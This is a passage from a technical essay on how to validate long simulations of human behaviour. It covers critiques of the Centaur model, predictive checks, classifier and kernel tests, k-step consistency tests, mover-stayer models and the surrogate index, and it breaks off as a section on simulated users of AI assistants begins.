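In the two-step task, a player chooses one of two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet it reaches. Each spaceship usually goes to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other one. If a player finds treasure after one of these unusual trips, a player who just repeats rewarded choices will take the same spaceship again, while one who thinks about the routes will take the other, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. Some people play one way, some the other, and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated players showed the same range, so it had not merely learned to imitate an average participant.

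In the remaining test, Centaur took the role of a participant predicting how others would play four economic games. It predicted human players correctly 64 per cent of the time, and artificial players with matching statistics 35 per cent of the time. People in the original study showed a similar difference. Making the same mistakes as people is a good sign in a model, but this test provides little evidence about long runs.

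All three tests compare summaries of whole runs, such as average reward or a player's general style. A simulation could pass them and still be wrong about how behaviour changes from one round to the next.

### Three harder tests

Namazova and colleagues looked at these changes within a run. They accept that a simulator need not explain behaviour, just as AlphaFold, the program in their title, predicts protein structures without modelling how proteins fold. But they require simulated participants to show the patterns that psychologists designed the tasks to reveal. Marcel Binz advised them on using and evaluating Centaur, so simple misuse of the model is unlikely to explain their findings.

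In the reversal task, players choose between two slot machines whose odds swap after round 50 of 100. Centaur predicted the artificial players' next choices from their histories better than Llama did, but Llama reproduced their behavior better in free-running simulation. Llama's simulated players moved to the other machine after the swap much as the artificial players did, whereas Centaur's shifted only weakly on average and varied widely across the 32 runs. In some runs, Centaur settled on one machine after the first few rounds and never switched. In others, it seemed to pick at random throughout.

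A run of 95 identical choices is likely only if Centaur gives each repeat a probability of about 0.99. At 0.95, fewer than one in a hundred runs of that length would contain no switch. Centaur may have reached these probabilities because it inferred from the history what kind of player it was imitating. After thirty identical choices, the text looks like the record of someone who always presses the same button, so another repeat becomes more probable. The artificial players in the one-step test switched often, so their histories would not have made repeats increasingly probable in this way.

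This test is seriously limited because a learning model generated the choices Centaur had to predict. Centaur's one-step score therefore does not show how well it predicts people in this task, and there are no human runs to compare with its simulations. Psych-101 includes a reversal task, but with repeated swaps. Some real participants press one button throughout or press at random, so a few of Centaur's strange runs might be realistic. But people generally switch buttons some rounds after a swap, and a simulator that often fails to do so would be a poor choice for piloting a reversal experiment.

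Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with the version of Llama that Meta had trained further to follow instructions, but Centaur was built on the version without this training. Llama's better reversals may therefore come from its training as an assistant, so they are not clear evidence that fine-tuning on human choices made simulation worse.

For the horizon task, Namazova and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to data from 25 of 31 human participants, then tested it and Centaur on the other six. The two models were about equally good at one-step prediction. Centaur then played through the games of all 31 participants. People explore more when they have six free choices than when they have only one, and in the longer games they increasingly choose the better machine. Centaur showed no effect of game length, and its choices did not improve the way people's did.

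The Wisconsin card-sorting test was not in Centaur's training data. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to work out from feedback which rule applies. The rule changes from time to time. Namazova and colleagues used records of 375 students and held out 20 per cent of them for testing. A four-parameter model of attention and learning beat Centaur at both one-step prediction and simulation. Centaur made far more of both typical errors, sticking to a rule after negative feedback and dropping a rule after positive feedback.

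| Task | Source of the choices to predict | One-step prediction | Free-running simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Artificial players | Centaur better than Llama | Llama closer to the artificial players |
| Horizon | 31 people | Centaur level with a simple learning model | Centaur lacks the effect of game length |
| Card sorting | 375 people | Simple model better than Centaur | Simple model better than Centaur |

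Only the reversal and horizon tasks show a gap between prediction and simulation. Centaur was weak at both prediction and simulation on the card-sorting test, which is a failure to transfer to a new task. Papers from 2026 still cite the critique as a preprint.

### Why the horizon task gave opposite results

Binz and colleagues count the horizon task as a success for Centaur, while Namazova and colleagues count it as a failure. Both can be right, because they measured different things. Suppose people choose the less familiar machine 40 per cent of the time in short games and 50 per cent in long ones. A simulated player that chooses it 45 per cent of the time in both matches people's average rate of exploration but misses their tendency to explore more in longer games.

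This mistake barely raises a model's log loss. Predicting 45 per cent where the true figures are 40 and 50 adds about 0.005 nats to the loss on the first free choice of a game. Half of the games have one free choice and half have six, so the increase averaged over all free choices is below 0.0015 nats. The effect the task was designed to measure therefore barely affects the one-step score.

Hou's benchmark supports this explanation. After seeing one machine more often than the other, the six test participants chose the less familiar machine 10 percentage points more often in long games than in short ones. Given the same histories, eight models predicted differences of between −0.5 and 2.6 points. One of the eight was Minitaur, an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur. Compounding error cannot be the cause, because Minitaur was predicting from human histories. Its one-step predictions already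 lacked the effect, and a good average score hid this.

The result comes from only six participants, and Binz and colleagues found that Minitaur generalises less well to unfamiliar experiments than the full Centaur does, although the horizon task was in Minitaur's training data. The result may not hold for Centaur, which would need to be tested directly. It still shows that researchers can look for some behavioural signatures in one-step predictions before they run any simulation.

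### Playing well and predicting people

Hou's benchmark also tests whether a model that performs well in an experiment predicts human participants well. Three of its 24 tasks have two versions, one where the model predicts people and one where it plays for itself. Nox, one of the small decision models, did best of the seven open models on most measures.

| Model | Card sorting: log loss on people | Card sorting: correct when playing | Horizon: log loss on people | Horizon: better machine when playing |
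|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.386 | 25.0% | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 1.431 | 31.4% | 0.503 | 66.4% |
| Minitaur | 1.344 | 28.2% | 0.409 | 71.7% |
| Nox | 1.552 | 32.1% | 0.408 | 86.0% |
| Simple model fitted to people | 0.840 | 48.9% | 0.400 | 74.6% |

In the horizon task, Nox was the best open model both at predicting people's choices and at playing. In card sorting, it again played best but predicted people's choices worse than random guessing. Minitaur predicted them best in that task, but only slightly better than guessing.

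The playing scores measure success, not likeness to people. In the horizon task, Nox chose the better machine far more often than the simple model fitted to people did. That would make Nox a good player but quite possibly an unrealistic participant. The difference is clearer in a third task, Mouselab, where players uncover hidden payoffs before a route is chosen. The human participants had to pay for each payoff they uncovered, but in Hou's playing version uncovering them was free. The general-purpose model Qwen uncovered almost everything, which is sensible when uncovering is free, and earned the most of the open models. But people who have to pay do not uncover everything, and Qwen predicted them much worse than random guessing.

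The card-sorting errors are a better measure of how closely a model resembles people. People stuck to a wrong rule on 7 per cent of trials and dropped a correct one on 2 per cent. Minitaur's rates were 22 and 15 per cent, and random choice gave 17 per cent for both. The simple model came much closer to people, at 9 and 5 per cent. These results agree with Namazova and colleagues' findings on the larger Centaur.

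People saw real cards while the language models read descriptions of them, but the text alone does not explain the models' poor card sorting. On 74 decisions taken from two participants' sessions, Claude models that could reason before answering got about 65 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent that people achieve on the whole test. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that nobody has given the text versions of Centaur's experiments to human participants, so we do not know whether people would behave the same way in them. This is a fair objection to any close comparison between people and models.

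A simulated player's behaviour also depends on how the program turns the model's probabilities into choices. In a game with changing odds, Minitaur chose the same machine on all 800 trials because Hou's program always took the most probable option. The probability Minitaur gave that machine varied between 0.56 and 0.93, so drawing choices at random from the probabilities would have picked the other machine on between 7 and 44 per cent of trials. When a simulated player never switches, the way the program drew its choices should therefore be checked before the behaviour is attributed to the model. Always taking the most probable option does not explain the stuck runs in the reversal task, because Namazova and colleagues drew those choices at random.

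### Removing the instructions

Centaur can simulate people in a new experiment only if its choices depend on the description of that experiment. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), a comment by Wei Liu and Nai Ding in the journal *National Science Open*, tests this by altering the text Centaur receives. They used the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. They deleted the instructions in one condition, deleted everything except the participant's choices in another, and replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time in a third.

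Centaur's predictions became significantly worse in all three conditions. It still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or was told to answer J, and on two tasks when it had only past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns.

The condition with the false order is weaker evidence than it looks, because Centaur's failure to answer J could reflect either poor comprehension or sensible use of the history. The participants in the records had never received this order and did not always choose J. After a few rounds, the history therefore looks like that of someone ignoring the instruction, and a good predictor should stop predicting J.

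A free-running simulation would distinguish between these explanations, because the history would contain no human choices that contradict the instruction. If simulated participants told to answer J did not do so from the first round, there would be little doubt that the instructions were not affecting Centaur's choices. Liu and Ding measured only one-step prediction, so their results do not show how Centaur behaves in a free-running simulation. They do show that a high one-step score is possible without the instructions, so such a score is poor evidence that a simulation would respond correctly to new instructions.

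### What smaller models use

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined the suspicion of shortcuts more thoroughly. They fine-tuned fourteen language models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. For eight of these models and 27 experiments, they measured how much predictive information remained after they removed parts of the text:

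$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible answers, so $\ln k$ is the log loss of random guessing, and $L$ is the model's log loss with the altered or the full text. An $R$ of 1 means the model predicts as well with the altered text as with the full text, and 0 means it does no better than guessing.

| What remains in the text | $R$ |
|---|---|
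| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices and the layout, with stimuli and feedback replaced by vague words | −0.12 |
| Past choices only, with a list of possible answers | −0.26 |

The small loss from removing instructions is consistent with Liu and Ding's result. But on average the models depended heavily on what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, which is evidence against the idea that the models merely continue a pattern of choices. However, Xie and Zhu reported in 2025 that Centaur keeps much of its accuracy with only the choice history, and Oh and Gobet agree that this holds for the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu examined.

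The negative scores are a reason for caution, however. A model that lacked information and made suitably uncertain predictions would score about 0. Scores below 0 mean that the models made confident predictions that were wrong, probably because the altered texts looked unlike anything in their training. The test therefore shows what information these models use, but not how much a model could predict from past choices alone. Measuring that would require training another model on the shortened texts.

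Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly matters for one-step prediction within the training experiments. With enough added parameters, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. Eight models trained the same way had log losses between 0.509 and 0.537 on new participants. On 18 experiments outside the training data, the range widened to 0.79–1.03, and the largest models did best.

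Oh and Gobet suggest using language models trained on human choices to estimate the best attainable score in a familiar experiment. When models of very different sizes all stop improving at about the same point, much of the remaining loss may well be human randomness. The models could also share a limit, since they all learned from the same records with the same objective. Similar scores also do not guarantee similar simulations. A difference of 0.028 nats per choice adds up to 2.8 nats over 100 choices, and at that level Pinsker's inequality no longer restricts how different two sets of runs can be. Oh and Gobet's main experiments do not include free-running simulation, so it is unknown whether the smallest model would behave like the largest when left to play alone.

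### Theories discovered on simulated participants

The best evidence that Centaur's simulated behaviour can be useful comes from *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, which used Centaur in place of people to search for psychological theories. Its authors include Jagadish, Schulz and Griffiths, who helped build Centaur, and Strittmatter, who co-wrote the critique with Namazova. They accept that Centaur differs from people in some respects.

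The task was to choose between two products using up to five ratings of differing reliability. The search began with two simple theories. In Take-The-Best, people look at the most reliable rating on which the products differ and ignore the rest. In Tallying, they count how many ratings favour each product. In each of 25 cycles, language-model agents designed experiments for which the current theories predicted different results, and 25 simulated participants completed about 96 trials of each. The program then rewrote whichever theory had done worse.

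The final theories were tested on ten experiments with real people. The error below is the typical difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a product, calculated from the paper's mean squared errors.

| Theory | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tallying | 40 |
| Take-The-Best | 33 |
| Two theories discovered on Centaur | 14 and 18 |
| Two theories discovered on people | 13 and 13 |

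The theories that the program found using Centaur did almost as well as those it had found using real participants, even though the latter had been developed on these same ten experiments. If Centaur's choices had been seriously wrong in this task, the search would probably have produced theories that described Centaur but failed on people. However, the starting theories were easy to beat, because both ignore how much better one product's rating is, which people presumably take into account.

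The task also made simulation easier. According to the paper, the products on each trial do not depend on earlier choices, participants receive no feedback, and the task closely resembles one in the training data. An odd choice by a simulated participant therefore cannot produce a payout that skews the next choice, as it can with slot machines. In this respect, the test falls between one-step prediction and a full free-running simulation.

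*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* proposes starting a search on simulated participants and moving to real ones when the rival theories begin to make similar predictions or the experiments move away from the training data. Results from the reversal task suggest also moving to real people as soon as participants receive feedback on their own choices. Some of Centaur's simulated players never switched, even though a reversal task was in Centaur's training data and the rival explanations predict very different behaviour after the swap.

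## Ways to validate a long simulation

The two teams that tested Centaur on the horizon task disagreed because they meant different things by an accurate simulation. A simulation can be accurate in at least four ways. It can match one individual's path, choice by choice. It can match the distribution of real paths across many runs. It can reproduce particular behavioural signatures. Or it can lead to the same decision as real data would, such as which of two assistants to release.

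### One path, many paths and decisions

A simulation that draws its actions at random can match the distribution of paths perfectly without reproducing any individual player's path. An exact copy of the player who picks machine A with probability 0.8 agrees with that player in only 68 per cent of rounds on average. A program that always picks A agrees in 80 per cent, even though a real record contains about 20 pulls of B. Scoring simulations by agreement would therefore rank the program that always picks A above the exact copy.

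If a simulation has the right distribution of paths, everything computed from a large batch of runs is right, including every signature. But a simulation can match every signature and still have the wrong distribution of paths, and it can lead to the right decision with badly wrong numbers. Suppose 20 per cent of real users abandon one assistant and 30 per cent abandon another, while the simulated rates are 40 and 55 per cent. A developer who wants to keep users would still pick the right assistant. If the real rates were 20 and 21 per cent, however, errors of one percentage point could reverse the choice. Whether a simulation is good enough for a decision therefore depends partly on how close the options are.

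Some studies validate a simulation in several of these senses at once. *Revealing dichotomous prior biases in social anxiety through a social prism model* tested whether simulated participants matched real participants' responses more often than a coin toss would. It then correlated the real and simulated rates of negative responses across participants, and tested whether the simulated data showed the same link between anxiety and stimulus type as the real data. The parameters came from the same participants' data, so the paper presents these as tests of what the model can generate, not of how well it predicts new people.

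Another study of social anxiety, *A Reduced Self-Positive Belief Underpins Greater Sensitivity to Negative Evaluation*, came closer to testing whether a simulation leads to the same conclusion. It used fitted models to simulate 100 experiments and ran the same statistical tests on them as on the real data. With one of the models, almost all the main effects and interactions reappeared in over 95 per cent of the simulated experiments. However, each simulated experiment had 1,000 participants, more than the researchers could feasibly test, and small effects reach statistical significance more easily in large samples. A test of whether a simulation leads to the same conclusion should simulate as many participants as the real experiment had.

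### Error curves over longer runs

The most direct way to see how far ahead a simulation can be trusted is to measure its error at several horizons. The researcher picks many points in held-out records, gives the model the true history up to each point, and lets it run freely for $k$ steps, perhaps 1,000 times. The share of runs that choose A at step $k$ serves as the model's probability of A, which the researcher scores against the person's actual choice. Repeating this for several values of $k$ gives a curve of error against horizon. Yan and colleagues used a similar procedure to measure the error curve for their humanoid robot, except that they took the robot's actions from the record.

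The loss usually rises with $k$ even for an exact model, because the distant future is harder to predict. To separate this effect from the model's mistakes, a researcher can fit a second model that predicts the choice $k$ steps ahead directly, without simulating the steps in between. If the direct model has a lower loss, the free-running simulation is missing something predictable from the history.

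A falling error can also be misleading. For example, a player might repeat their last choice between two machines with probability 0.9, while the model repeats it with probability 0.8.

| Steps ahead | Real probability of being on the same machine | Model's probability | Excess log loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

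After 20 steps the excess has nearly vanished, because by then knowing the starting machine barely helps predict the current one. But the simulation has not improved, since its players still stay on a machine for 5 rounds on average, while real players stay for 10. The curve scores each future step separately, so it can't detect errors in how the steps relate to each other.

A record is also not enough for such a test, because once a simulated user writes a message that the real user didn't, the recorded reply no longer fits. The researcher then needs the assistant itself, or a model of it, to produce a new reply, and errors in that model will also affect the curve.

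### Predictive checks

To test for behavioural signatures, researchers simulate whole data sets and analyse them like real ones. In a posterior predictive check, the full version of this test, they draw parameter values from the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is after fitting. They simulate as many players and rounds as the real data contain and compute a statistic, such as the average number of switches. They repeat this many times and see where the real value falls among the simulated ones. If real players switched 12 times on average and 95 per cent of simulated data sets gave an average between 4 and 7, the model would fail on switching.

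The model must generate the history itself. Wilson and Collins note that some researchers instead compute such statistics from predictions based on participants' real histories. This takes less work, but it only tests one-step prediction again.

A model can also fail a predictive check by performing better than the agents or users it was fitted to. Wilson and Collins simulate players who receive one of three signals in each round and must learn which of three buttons earns a reward. One group ignores the signals and learns only which button is rewarded most often overall. A second group learns a separate value for each button under each signal but chooses more randomly, so both groups improve at about the same rate. A model that uses the signals predicts the first group's choices better than the second's, because the first group chooses less randomly. But when that model plays on its own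 with the parameters fitted to the first group, it learns the task better than that group did. A simulated user with this fault would find a confusing assistant easy to use, so the assistant's developer would see no reason to fix it.

Predictive checks only cover the statistics that someone thought to check. They are also easier to pass on the data used to fit the model, because fitting may already have pushed the model towards matching those statistics. Researchers can reduce both problems by choosing the statistics before they fit the model and computing them on data from people who were left out of the fitting.

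### Two-sample tests with a classifier or a kernel

A two-sample test can compare real and simulated runs without a list of signatures. One version trains a classifier to tell them apart. The researcher labels equal numbers of each, trains the classifier on one part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest, keeping all runs from one person in the same part. If the classifier is right only half the time, the test has found no difference. *Professor Forcing* used a similar classifier, called a discriminator, during training, but applied it to a network's internal activity instead of the finished runs.

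The accuracy has a useful link to the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that real and simulated runs give to any event. The best possible classifier is right with probability

$$\frac{1 + \text{total variation distance}}{2}$$

An accuracy of 75 per cent on a large test set therefore shows that the distance is at least about 0.5. In the dead-key example, where 63 per cent of simulated runs got stuck, a classifier that checked for the dead key would be 82 per cent accurate.

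A result near 50 per cent is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be too weak or have too little data. With 200 test runs, an accuracy of 57 per cent is still compatible with guessing, but a true accuracy of 57 per cent would correspond to a distance of 0.14. Rare disasters also barely raise the accuracy. If 1 per cent of simulated runs went wildly wrong and the rest were perfect, even the best classifier would be right only 50.5 per cent of the time. Conversely, a classifier can score highly by detecting something irrelevant, such as punctuation in a simulated user's messages, so it is worth checking which features it relies on.

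The other common version uses a kernel, a function $K$ that scores how similar two runs are. The squared distance between real runs $x$ and simulated runs $y$ is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[K(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[K(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[K(x,y)]$$

where MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and $x'$ and $y'$ are further independent runs. If the two sets have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero. To judge whether a measured distance could be chance, the researcher shuffles the labels "real" and "simulated" many times and recomputes it.

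The kernel determines which differences the distance can detect. If $K$ multiplies the two runs' shares of A choices, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the average shares. This distance is zero even when half of real players pick A 90 per cent of the time and half pick it 10 per cent of the time, while every simulated player picks it 50 per cent of the time. With a characteristic kernel, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Arribas and colleagues used such a kernel to recover the known parameters of an artificial neuron from 50 spike trains, without using the likelihood.

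Arribas and colleagues also tried kernels that depend on the fitted model's own parameters, which made the fitting more stable. On recordings from human cortex, a model fitted with an ordinary penalty on large weights had a smaller distance under such a kernel than the model trained to reduce that distance. They conclude that such distances can't measure fit on their own. Researchers comparing several simulations should use one fixed kernel for all of them.

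### What a model can generate at all

Parameter space partitioning identifies the patterns a model produces over its whole range of parameters, not only at the fitted values. Steingroever and colleagues applied it to PVL-Delta, a four-parameter model of the Iowa gambling task. They tested every combination of 60 evenly spaced values per parameter, about 13 million in total. For each combination, they simulated 100 players for 100 rounds each, averaged their choices and classified the average by pattern.

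The model ranked both profitable decks, C and D, above both losing decks in 60 per cent of the combinations, and ranked the decks with rare losses, B and D, highest in 12 per cent. It ranked the losing decks above the profitable ones in only 0.6 per cent. Steingroever and colleagues then looked for strong preferences. Their standard was the average choices of people who drew at least 65 per cent of their cards from one pair of decks. The table also gives the share of the last 50 rounds in which players changed decks.

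| Strong preference | Share of 394 people | Share of parameter combinations | Switching, people | Switching, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 14% | 0.8% | 35% | 6% |
| A and B | 5% | 0.0003% | 43% | 0.4% |
| B and D | 35% | 1.6% | 47% | 7% |

Only about 36 of the 13 million parameter combinations produced a strong preference for the losing decks. The model's switching behavior is an equally serious problem for a long simulation. Among players with a clear preference, PVL-Delta's simulated players usually settle on one deck, whereas many people keep trying others. A few parameter combinations did produce frequent switching along with a strong preference for C and D, or for B and D.

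The middle columns are not strictly comparable. A person qualified by drawing 65 cards from a pair of decks, but a parameter setting had to reach the group's average for each of the two decks, which many people in the group presumably did not. The shares also depend on the scale used for the parameters. PVL-Delta's consistency parameter $c$ affects choices through $3^c - 1$, and a grid with even steps in $3^c - 1$ would give different percentages from one with even steps in $c$. A small share therefore does not mean that the model predicts few people will behave this way. A share of practically zero is more informative, because no method of fitting can produce the pattern.

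The same method exposed gaps in three related models. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Models for the Iowa Gambling Task* (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013) reports that the EV model cannot reproduce the preference for decks with rare losses, a failure expected from its utility function. PVL and a hybrid of EV and PVL cannot reproduce a strong preference for the losing decks combined with frequent switching.

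A developer can't search all the parameters of a large language model in this way, but can vary the few settings available to them, such as the persona in the prompt and the randomness of the sampling, and list the kinds of simulated users that result. If none of the simulated users ever gives up on a task, the developer can't use the simulator to estimate how many real users will.

### Recovery tests

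Wilson and Collins tested parameter recovery with 1,000 simulated players who each made 1,000 choices between two slot machines. Fitting recovered the multiplier in the choice formula best when it was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the learning rate was also harder to recover. The slot-machine model's multiplier of 2.5 is within the range, but real records are often only a tenth as long as these simulated ones.

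Model recovery tests whether fitting can also identify which model produced the simulated choices. Wilson and Collins simulated players from five models, fitted all five to every player and counted how often the comparison selected the right one. When the players were fairly noisy, the model that combines learning from rewards with a tendency to repeat choices was selected for only 30 per cent of the players it had generated. A researcher who always simulated with the selected model would therefore replace most of these players with simpler ones that lack one of the two tendencies. But when the combined model was selected, it was the right one 97 per cent of the time, assuming all five models were equally likely beforehand. The figure for the model that chooses at random was only 54 per cent.

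If recovery fails, improving the experiment may help more than improving the model. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that simulates the candidate models in many versions of an experiment and uses machine learning to estimate how informative each version would be. In slot-machine games, the method found payout probabilities that gave significantly better model recovery than the designs researchers commonly use.

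Recovery tests use no human data, so they can't show whether people resemble any of the candidate models. Wilson and Collins call success a best-case scenario. Researchers can get some evidence about people by changing their instructions and checking which parameters change. Steingroever and colleagues analysed an experiment in which some players of the Iowa gambling task were told that rewards mattered more than losses, others had to memorise numbers between choices, and others were told that the payoffs might change every ten cards. Each manipulation was meant to affect one parameter of the PVL-Delta model, and they worked for all but one parameter. If an instruction reliably changes a single parameter, researchers have some basis for simulating the instruction by changing that parameter.

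### Consistency tests on short records

Often the longest record is much shorter than the simulation it should support. Chemists face this when they study slow changes in molecules, because they can afford to compute only short stretches of movement. They divide the molecule's possible arrangements into a limited number of states and count how often it moves between them over a short interval $\tau$. This gives a matrix of transition probabilities $T(\tau)$, and multiplying the matrix by itself $k$ times predicts the transitions over $k$ intervals. The Chapman–Kolmogorov test compares this prediction with transitions counted directly over the longer interval:

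$$T(\tau)^k \approx T(k\tau)$$

*Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport via Machine-Learned Force Fields* describes the test as central to the theory of such models. The test needs records only $k$ intervals long, and different stretches can come from different records. For a behaviour model with a longer memory, one can simulate $k$ steps from real starting points and compare the resulting frequencies with the real ones, without using matrices.

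Suppose half of all people repeat their last choice between two options with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. A model that treats everyone alike learns a probability of 0.7. This error doesn't show in one-step frequencies, because people repeat 70 per cent of the time overall, but over more steps the model's behaviour diverges from the population's.

| Steps | Same option as at the start, people | Same option, model | Repeats at every step, people | Repeats at every step, model |
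|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.061 | 0.0008 |

People make ten repeats in a row six times as often as the model does. Much shorter records can reveal the problem. After two steps, 66 per cent of people are on the option they started with, while the model predicts 58 per cent. With 600 people who made only three choices each, that gap would be about four standard errors.

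At 20 steps the share on the starting option agrees again, but unbroken streaks are 76 times too rare in the simulation. A consistency test should therefore cover several values of $k$ and more than one statistic. Two steps may also be too few, since an error too small to measure at two steps can be large at ten.

A model with a longer memory could pass. After ten repeats, the person almost certainly belongs to the group that repeats with probability 0.9, and the model can predict accordingly. In a free-running simulation, such a model's own early choices would determine which kind of person it simulates from then on. Something similar may have happened in Centaur's stuck runs, so simulated players can settle into habits without the model having failed, as long as the right share of them do.

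### Movers and stayers

The best-known case in social science of a model failing a $k$-step test comes from Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy, who in 1955 used American social security records to study how workers moved between industries. They averaged the observed quarter-to-quarter transitions and multiplied the resulting matrix by itself to predict 4, 8 and 11 quarters ahead, as Singer and Spilerman (1976) recount in *Some Methodological Issues in the Analysis of Longitudinal Surveys*. In every industry and at every horizon, more workers were in their original industry than the model predicted, and the gap grew with the horizon.

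Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy suggested that the workforce contained two kinds of people. Stayers never leave their industry, and movers change according to a common matrix $M$. If a fraction $s_i$ of the workers in industry $i$ are stayers, the probability of being there again after $k$ quarters is

$$P_{ii}(k) = s_i + (1 - s_i)\,(M^k)_{ii}$$

The stayers' part does not shrink as $k$ grows. This mover–stayer model accounted for much of the gap, but not all. According to *Statistical inference for a mixture of Markov jump processes* (2021), it was the first mixture of Markov chains in the literature, and researchers have since used it in fields including medicine, farming and credit risk. *A mover-stayer model with time-dependent stayer fraction* (2025) objects that the usual versions fix each person's status as a mover or stayer at the start, which is often unrealistic.

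A consistency test can fail for several reasons, so a failure alone doesn't identify the cause. Singer and Spilerman list other features that could produce the same gap, such as rates of moving that change over time and a strong influence of past jobs. In *Clustering on the Main Diagonal in Mobility Matrices*, they add that the gap can arise when everyone follows the same rule but the chance of leaving a job depends on how long a person has held it. Errors in recording people's answers can also cause it.

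These explanations may fit the same records but give different simulations. Suppose a simulated factory closure puts every worker in a new job. If some people are stayers by nature, they will keep the new job as they kept the old one. If people become attached to a job only with time, everyone starts again with no attachment, and many more will leave in the first year. Both models could pass the $k$-step test on the original records, which contain no such closure.

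Whether a model seems compatible with the data can also depend on the assumed length of a step. Singer and Spilerman give an example with two states, in which people have a 1/4 probability of remaining in one state over a quarter and a 3/8 probability of remaining in the other. No set of six-week probabilities, applied twice, gives these quarterly figures, but a set of four-week probabilities applied three times does. Someone who records users once a day and simulates them message by message should have a reason for thinking that behaviour follows the shorter step.

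### The surrogate index

If the only question is whether a change will have a good long-run effect, simulating every step is unnecessary. In 2019, Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed the surrogate index for this purpose. It combines a short experiment on the change with older observational records that include the final outcome.

Suppose a company tests a new assistant for one month and wants to know its effect on how many people still use it after two years. The older records contain each user's first month and whether the user was still there two years later. The company uses these records to fit a function $h(S, X)$, which predicts the two-year outcome from first-month behaviour $S$ and background characteristics $X$. It then computes $h$ for everyone in the new experiment and compares the averages:

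$$\text{estimated long-run effect} = \overline{h(S,X)}_{\text{new assistant}} - \overline{h(S,X)}_{\text{old assistant}}$$

Suppose 60 per cent of heavy first-month users in the old records stayed for two years, compared with 20 per cent of light users. If the new assistant raises the share of heavy users from 30 to 45 per cent, predicted retention rises from 32 to 38 per cent, an estimated effect of 6 percentage points.

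This estimate is right only under three strong assumptions. The experiment must assign the assistants at random, or otherwise make the two groups comparable. The new assistant must affect the two-year outcome only through the first-month behaviour that the company measured, an assumption called surrogacy. The relation between first-month behaviour and the final outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the older records. If people use the new assistant heavily in the first month because it is new, surrogacy fails and the 6-point estimate is too high. The company can't tell from one month of data whether this is happening.

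Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of results. They could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years using only employment in the first year and a half. This is encouraging, but one programme isn't enough to show that surrogacy holds elsewhere. It seems more likely to hold for a familiar kind of training course than for an AI system unlike anything in the older records.

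A surrogate index is useful for checking a simulation because it estimates a long-run effect in a different way, though it produces no runs or behavioural signatures. If a two-year simulation predicts that the new assistant will lose users and the index predicts that it will gain them, at least one of the two rests on a false assumption, and acting on either before finding out which would be rash.

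### An order for the tests

Some tests take much more effort than others, so it makes sense to start with those that can rule out a model before anyone runs long simulations. Before running any tests, the researcher should write down what the simulation is for, which signatures it must reproduce and how large an error would change the decision. Otherwise it is too easy to accept the model afterwards because of whatever it happened to get right.

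| Order | Test | What a pass justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameter and model recovery | Interpreting the fitted parameters and the choice between candidates, if people resemble one of them |
| 2 | Parameter space partitioning | Continuing with the model, since it can produce the required patterns |
| 3 | Log loss on held-out people | Predicting the next action in the same task |
| 4 | $k$-step consistency and error curves | Simulating up to $k$ steps, for the quantities compared |
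| 5 | Predictive checks on free-running simulations | Studying the signatures checked |
| 6 | Classifier or kernel test on whole runs | Cautious use for questions nobody listed in advance, except those about rare events |
| 7 | Comparison with past decisions | Choosing between options similar to the past ones |

For a language model, recovery tests are usually impractical, and a developer would begin by varying the prompts and sampling settings. The signature to check also depends on the field. It might be how often users give up in conversations or how often cars collide in traffic.

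The comparison with past decisions requires old experiments with known results. A company could simulate 20 earlier comparisons of two products and count how often the simulated customers prefer the same product as the real customers did. A simulator that chose at random would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. The old results must not have been in the simulator's training data, which is hard to guarantee for a language model. A simulator that exaggerates every rate by a similar amount may also pass this test but fail a predictive check, which would make it suitable for ranking products but not for forecasting sales.

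Passing a test supports the model only under conditions like those tested. A new task requires at least a test in the style of the generalisation criterion. Likewise, if the longest records have 50 steps and the simulation has 500, the tests can directly support only the first 50. For the later steps, the researcher needs to argue that no slow process, such as fatigue or growing trust, is changing behaviour, and that errors fade instead of growing. Drift or stuck players in a 500-step run can refute this argument, but only longer records can confirm it.

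## Simulated users of AI assistants

Several studies have compared simulated users of AI assistants with real people, and their conclusions conflict. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) recommends simulated users as a cheap substitute for human evaluation, whereas *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) calls them unreliable. The two studies measured different things, and neither followed a user beyond one session.

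### How a language model plays a user

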